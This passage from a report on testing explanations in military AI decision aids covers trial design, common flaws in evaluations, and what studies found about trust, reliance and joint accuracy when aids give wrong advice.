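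The wrong outputs should be mistakes that the aid really makes. Seven of the 22 studies in the review used simulated AI. A tester who simulates an aid can choose when it fails, but must also invent the explanations for those failures. If the aid labels a tractor as a tank, a real heat map might highlight the mud, while an invented one might highlight the tractor and look reasonable. Users could then appear worse at catching mistakes than they would be with the real aid, or better if the invented explanations look odd.

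An aid can label a tank correctly because of the mud around it, so some correct outputs should have poor explanations. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that separates whether the advice is correct from whether the explanation is correct. Without this distinction, an analyst who rejects the tank label because the heat map looks suspicious counts only as under-relying on the aid, even though she has noticed a real weakness in it.

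Testers also have to decide how many wrong outputs to include. If the aid errs in 5% of cases, a test of 100 vehicles would contain only five mistakes, and a single decision would change a user's measured over-reliance by 20 percentage points. Including 20 mistakes gives a steadier result, but may make users more suspicious than they would be in service. Testers can use the measured acceptance rates to estimate joint accuracy at the real error rate. If the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, the rates in the example would give 78.5 correct decisions without an explanation, about 87 with X and 89 with Y, so the aid alone would now be more accurate than users with either explanation. This estimate is rough, since people probably accept more outputs from an aid that rarely fails.

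Participants should be trained military users who do this kind of work. They know things that affect whether an explanation is useful, such as what an engine looks like in a thermal image after an hour in the cold. They should practise with the aid before the test, or the results will mostly reflect their first impressions of it.

Time limits should come from the real task and include the time needed to read the explanation. Without such a limit, an analyst who normally has a minute for each image might benefit from an explanation that she could never finish reading in service. The clock for the advice should start after she gives her first judgement, so that giving it doesn't use up her time. Testers need to decide beforehand how to count cases where she runs out of time, because leaving them out will make a long explanation look better than it is.

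The number of users depends on how much they differ from one another and how small an improvement the project wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

To detect an improvement of 0.6 in d′ when it varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.8, the project needs 28 users per group, or 112 for all four. Few armed forces can spare that many imagery analysts. If the same people use the aid with and without the explanation, on different images, about 14 are enough for that one comparison, assuming the change in d′ also has a standard deviation of 0.8. Half of them should start with the explanation, because what they learn from it may still help them after it is removed.

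The project should write down its main outcome and the number of users before the trial starts. Five measures and three comparisons give 15 chances to find a difference. If these were independent and the explanation had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 54%. The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the project may still be tempted to report whichever result looks best. For trust calibration, d′ is a sensible main outcome, along with a requirement that joint accuracy not fall. A classified project that can't publish its plan could deposit it with an independent evaluator.

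Evaluators also have to decide what result would be good enough, which no formula can determine. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of two surgeons who both succeed in 90% of operations. That rate might be poor for a carpal tunnel specialist but would be extraordinary for a spine surgeon. The researchers conclude that such thresholds come from policy. For the vehicle aid, the commander who will act on the labels should decide, before seeing the results, how many wrongful acceptances are tolerable.

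### Common flaws

Four flaws can make a poor explanation look like a success, and the invented test shows what each one would hide.

- **No wrong outputs.** If the test contained only the 80 right outputs, users would accept 72 with either explanation. X and Y would look equally good.
- **No score for the aid alone.** A report could announce that X adds three correct decisions to the 74 that users make with the bare output. It wouldn't mention that the aid deciding by itself would add six.
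- **Students or other untrained participants.** In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople, and the average study recruited about 309 participants. Such numbers allow precise estimates, but for the wrong population. A student who can't recognise a missile launcher may gain a lot from an explanation that tells an experienced analyst nothing new, or may miss a clue in it that the analyst would notice immediately.
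- **Higher trust reported as success.** Users accept 87 outputs with X and only 78 with Y. A supplier who treated acceptance as a sign of trust, and trust as the goal, would choose X.

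## What the trials found about trust, reliance and satisfaction

In trials of AI systems that advise people, explanations have often raised users' stated trust but have much less often helped them reject wrong advice. Several trials with a military connection report nothing about wrong advice. The most encouraging result comes from an American experiment with unmanned vehicles. Several civilian experiments found no benefit, and in some, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

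### What the STO has published

No known controlled STO trial measures whether an explanation helps users reject wrong outputs. One may exist, since armed forces don't publish all their research. The public STO record consists of recommendations, designs and demonstrations.

The reasons may be partly practical, since each nation pays for its own scientists' time and a trial with four groups could easily need over a hundred trained analysts. A smaller trial is feasible, though. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, by Nitzl, Cyran and other researchers from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a German experiment with 30 participants on what AI adds to the work of military intelligence analysts. The experiment was meant to test the usefulness of the AI rather than of its explanations.

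### Trials with a military connection

The experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies committee reviewed, is the best evidence that explanations can improve reliance. An agent recommended plans for unmanned vehicles, and when it also gave its reasoning, people accepted more of its good advice and rejected more of its bad advice. Explanation Y has a similar effect in the invented test of vehicle labels.

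The Australian experiments are harder to interpret. Australia is a NATO partner, and its Defence Science and Technology Group funded researchers at the University of Melbourne to study explanations for military commanders. The researchers used existing theories of how people understand complex situations to decide which parts of an AI system's decision-making to present. Participants then worked on a resource allocation task with help from an AI planning agent, either with these explanations or without any. According to the university's *Explaining AI decisions*, people performed better and trusted the agent more when they had the explanations.

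This is a real comparison on a task that resembles staff work, and better performance matters more than better ratings. But the university's summary doesn't give the number of participants, the size of either effect, or how many bad recommendations people followed. If the agent usually allocated resources better than the participants did, the explanations may have helped only by making people follow it more often, as explanation X did.

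The results were good enough to lead to a further three-year project with the same defence agency, on complex maritime scenarios. Its users are intelligence analysts who must judge whether a decision and the information behind it deserve trust. This task is closer to trust calibration than the original finding that trust went up.

In an American pilot study of how trust forms, Shortland, Cohn and colleagues gave 263 civilians simulated medical triage scenarios and an AI tool to support their decisions. The researchers deliberately chose people with no medical or triage training, to study trust without the influence of expertise. Explanations seemed to reinforce trust that participants already had, but not to create it.

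If the same happened in a headquarters, explanations would be unlikely to correct misplaced trust. An officer who already trusted an aid too much would take its reasons as further proof, while a sceptical colleague would remain sceptical even when the aid was right. The gap between them would grow even though they had read the same explanation. However, the study measured the trust that civilians reported, and trained medics might react differently because they can judge whether a reason is medically sound.

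Stated trust also rose in research on targeting decisions, but the evidence is second-hand. Trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, how much they thought was at stake, and the information on the interface, according to the abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by an American security expert. A reader commented below the post that people generally trusted the AI more when they could see more about its inputs. The strike scenarios in the second study came with three points of source data.

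Three points of source data could help an analyst catch a mistake, for example if one of them was an outdated photograph. They could also reassure people who never examine them, and trust could rise in either case.

In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that participants who rated themselves as non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. A follow-up survey suggested that they did so consciously. Changing the presentation does not help users judge whether a recommendation is correct. In this study, the recommendations concerned user interface settings, so a bad one would have done little harm.

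Hood found more encouraging results for experienced professionals, who were more accurate at cognitive tasks when they worked with more explainable agents. Accuracy is a better measure than acceptance, but it doesn't show whether they caught more of an agent's mistakes or just followed more of its good advice.

### The Delft experiments on teamwork

Verhagen's Delft thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, examines how the effect of an explanation depends on the way people and machines share their work, a question the other trials mostly leave out. Its main practical setting is firefighting. The thesis distinguishes *transparency*, in which an agent discloses information, from *explainability*, in which it clarifies that information. For example, an agent might disclose that "I am going to the north corridor" and then explain, "because the heat there suggests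 a fire."

The central variable is *interdependence*, or how much the partners depend on each other. They may work separately and combine their results at the end. One may have to wait for the other to finish, or they may take turns on the same task. In the closest form, they work at the same time or carry out an action together. In simulations, the form of interdependence influenced how transparency and explanations affected the team, so a result from one form may not hold for another.

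In a separate experiment, Verhagen compared how people adjusted their trust under different forms of interdependence. He measured their perceived trust and whether they relied on the machine appropriately. The results, which he calls first evidence, suggest that acting jointly with a machine helps people match their trust to its reliability more accurately. The likely cause is the shared work rather than better explanations. Someone who lifts an obstacle together with a robot can feel when it is having difficulty lifting, instead of having to rely on a message that the obstacle is gone.

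A planning staff that builds a course of action step by step with an aid might learn more about the aid's weaknesses than one that receives three finished plans with written reasons. The thesis did not test this with military staff, but it is worth a trial because changing how people work with an aid could take fewer resources than generating better explanations.

Another Delft experiment concerned moral decisions, such as those firefighters face when they can't rescue everyone at once. The results suggest that people would rather be more involved than leave more to the agent. People also took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. This gives some experimental support to Baber's advice that explanations should cover consequences, though on grounds of moral responsibility rather than accuracy.

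An explanation with this effect could be valuable to armed forces, which want a person to take responsibility for what an AI system does. Suppose a decision aid shows a commander that a faster route would leave a village without medical cover for two hours. She would find it hard to treat the choice as a technical matter that the software had settled. But if she had no time to consider another route, she would feel more responsible without having more control.

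The last part moved from simulations to a physical robot. Firefighters who steer a robot by camera see very little in smoke, so Verhagen designed a system called TEAMS that proposes where to go next, explains the proposal and then drives there by itself. He evaluated it with people who operated it in person, and with non-experts and firefighting experts who watched videos. He concludes that users need training and that the system needs better software and further refinement with users. The limitations he lists include ecological validity, meaning how closely the experiments resemble real conditions. He also notes that the studies paired one person with one agent, while a commander works with a staff.

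### Civilian experiments on wrong advice

Tim Miller, who proposed that aids should offer evidence instead of recommendations, led the Melbourne research for the Australian defence agency but has become a sharp critic of explanations in decision support. In his 2023 review of civilian research, he concludes that explaining a machine's recommendations has had little effect on people's decisions. He cites six publications in support and three exceptions, one of them by Madumal and colleagues.

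The experiments by Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, which used a general task and members of the public, come closest to addressing the question of wrong advice. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. The researchers attribute this to participants not paying attention to the reasons they saw. Making people think before they followed the machine worked slightly better, but participants liked it least. A project that chose its interface by user satisfaction would therefore have rejected the version that best protected users from mistakes.

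People who do read an explanation can believe that they understand the information and become overconfident in their decisions, according to a study by Chromik and colleagues that Miller cites. Miller also reports, citing work by Eiband and colleagues, that this can happen even when the explanation contains no useful information. Military testers could check for this by adding a group that receives an empty explanation, such as "the system analysed the image and found it similar to known targets". If that sentence raises trust as much as the real explanation does, people aren't responding to the real explanation's content.

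Confidence scores calibrated trust better than explanations in at least one well-known comparison. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), crowdworkers predicted people's incomes from facts such as education and occupation. When participants could see the model's confidence, they relied on the model more in high-confidence cases. Explanations that scored how much each fact had contributed to the prediction did not improve trust calibration.

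Even the confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks, so that they can do better in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an aid marks 20 of its outputs as doubtful, and 11 of them are correct. An analyst who decides those 20 cases herself gains nothing if she also gets 11 right. With a second photograph that the AI did not have, she might get 15 right, four more than the AI.

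In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly that an AI system should both make its reasoning understandable and detect gaps in its knowledge, so that people can quickly learn when to rely on it. The paper does not report a trial. Its proposal fits the finding about confidence scores, but still needs a test in which people have to reject wrong outputs from such a system.

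More explanation can also lower trust. In an online experiment on teams with an AI teammate, researchers varied how much the agent explained and how independently it acted. Participants rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent, which the researchers described as counter-intuitive. The result would be less surprising if the explanations drew attention to limits that people hadn't noticed. In that case, the drop in trust might be an improvement, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

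Professional analysts may not use explanations at all. In a pilot deployment in cybersecurity operations, researchers built recording functions into the analysts' tools to observe their behaviour without interrupting them. The analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and their decisions did not become more accurate. This was only a pilot, but it took place in the analysts' normal working environment. Participants in a laboratory have nothing else to do, so they will probably read more of what is on the screen.

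### The results side by side

The table lists the trials with a result for at least one of the four measures. A blank means the available account gives no result for that measure.

| Trial | People and task | What the researchers compared | Satisfaction | Stated trust | Reliance | Joint accuracy or performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | People supervising unmanned vehicles | Basic information with and without the agent's reasoning | | | Correct acceptance up 11%, correct rejection up 12% | |
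| University of Melbourne | People allocating resources with a planning agent | Explanations or none | | Higher | | Better |
| Shortland and colleagues | 263 civilians doing simulated triage | Different availability of explanations | | Existing trust reinforced | | |
| Hood, non-experts | People choosing interface settings | Varied or constant presentation | | | More recommendations accepted | |
| Hood, professionals | Experienced people doing cognitive tasks | More or less explainable agents | | | | Better |
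| Verhagen's trust experiment | People working with a machine teammate | Forms of interdependence | | Probably better calibrated when acting jointly | | |
| Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues | Members of the public on a general task | Explanations or none | | | Over-reliance the same or higher | |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Members of the public on a general task | Thinking first or ordinary advice | Liked least | | Slightly less over-reliance | No significant change |
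| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | Crowdworkers predicting incomes | Confidence score or none | | | Better matched to the model's confidence | No improvement |
| Cybersecurity pilot | Analysts at work | Use of explanation tools | | | Tools hardly used | No improvement |

The table has only one result for satisfaction, although satisfaction is easy to measure. That result went in the opposite direction from the reliance result in the same row. No row records an explanation that improved satisfaction, trust calibration and joint accuracy together.

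The gaps also reflect what researchers choose to study. In the Netherlands, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) examined in *The Journey or the Destination* how transparency and a task's outcome affect people's trust in a robot that behaves unexpectedly. Cavagnetto, Hurter and colleagues tested heat maps for air traffic control and set out to measure workload, acceptance and the intention to use the system. These are sensible measures, but a controller can accept a system and intend to use it without noticing when it is wrong. In a cybersecurity experiment with 139 participants, Roch, Sievers and colleagues measured trust, usability and perceived workload, and also how well people performed the task together with the AI.

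Other reviews show the same mixture of measures. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 user studies and sorted their measures into six groups. An earlier review they describe found that questionnaires mostly asked about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Two studies can therefore both report that explanations worked when one measured whether people found them useful and the other measured whether people made correct decisions. According to a count cited in the Delft thesis, fewer than 1% of studies on explainable AI examine how effective explanations are with actual users at all.

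### Why the results conflict

The most plausible reason the results conflict is that some explanations let people check the advice and others don't. A participant who supervises vehicles can compare a reason such as "this vehicle reaches the gate first" with the positions on her screen. If another vehicle is closer, she has found a mistake. In the income experiment, a participant might learn that a person's education raised the prediction. That may be true of the model, but she can't find out what the person earns, so she can only judge whether the reason sounds sensible. It can sound sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

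This would also fit the good results with the Melbourne planning agent, since people can often check parts of an allocation, such as by adding up the resources. It remains an inference, because these experiments differ in many other ways. A military project could test it by giving one group of analysts a heat map and another group the same heat map with a second image of the vehicle. If only the analysts with the second image rejected more wrong labels, the project would do better to invest in additional sources than in better heat maps.

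Users need expertise to check an explanation. When the explanation for giving a casualty priority is a weak pulse, a medic can notice that the tool hasn't accounted for the bleeding, but a civilian has to decide whether to trust the tool without knowing if its reasoning is medically sound. That may be why explanations reinforced trust among the untrained participants, while Hood's professionals became more accurate with more explainable agents. The cybersecurity analysts were also professionals, but their expertise didn't help them benefit from the explanations, which they rarely opened.

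Experienced people can also rely on intuition instead of reading an explanation. Miller cites a 2003 study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition led to significantly better diagnoses in gastroenterology than working through hypotheses one at a time. He therefore warns against designs that try to suppress intuitive thinking. An officer who recognises a situation immediately may have little use for an explanation of an output she agrees with. She is more likely to need one when she disagrees with the output, and a trial that averages over all cases could miss a benefit concentrated in those few cases.

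The aid's error rate can also make the same explanation look good or bad, as with explanation X in the invented test. Researchers can detect this by varying the aid's accuracy. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* describes such an experiment on diagnosing anomalies. Thirty people worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and each completed one session with explanations and one without.

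Military testers could copy this design, but they would need more people. If the 30 participants divide evenly, each level of accuracy has ten. By the usual approximation, a test with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two levels only if the difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. Comparing each person's two sessions is more sensitive, so the design is better at showing whether explanations help overall than whether they help more when the agent is unreliable.

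### How far the findings apply to commanders

None of these trials tested a commander deciding with a staff, under a deadline, using an aid that is sometimes wrong. Mercado's experiment is still relevant to a watch officer choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles, provided she can see the facts behind the agent's reasons. It is much weaker evidence for a brigade plan, where many of the reasons concern what the enemy might do, which nobody can look up.

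The Melbourne result applies best to logistics staff who allocate trucks or fuel. It probably applies less well to the commander who approves their allocation, because she reviews a finished plan and may see only a summary of the explanation. The triage study is useful mainly for thinking about newcomers, such as an officer in her first week with an aid, who has not yet learned which reasons deserve attention.

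Experiments with members of the public are a poor guide to how many wrong outputs a trained officer would accept, because she knows more and has much stronger reasons to be careful. But Buçinca and colleagues attributed their results to inattention, and a tired officer handling several messages at once may pay even less attention than a paid volunteer. The cybersecurity pilot suggests that this concern applies to professionals too.

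The study that Schneier quotes found that trust varied with how much people thought was at stake, but participants who consider a hypothetical strike know that nobody will die. A commander facing a real strike might examine every reason the aid gives, or might follow the aid because that decision would be easier to defend later. Exercises in which experienced officers face an inquiry afterwards would come closer to reproducing these pressures than an online survey does.

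Commanders also get far less feedback than participants in an experiment. According to the Delft thesis, people adjust their trust over repeated interactions. A participant can work through dozens of cases in an hour and learn the right answer to each. A brigade commander might approve three plans in a month, and if one fails, she may never learn whether the cause was the enemy, the weather or the aid's advice.
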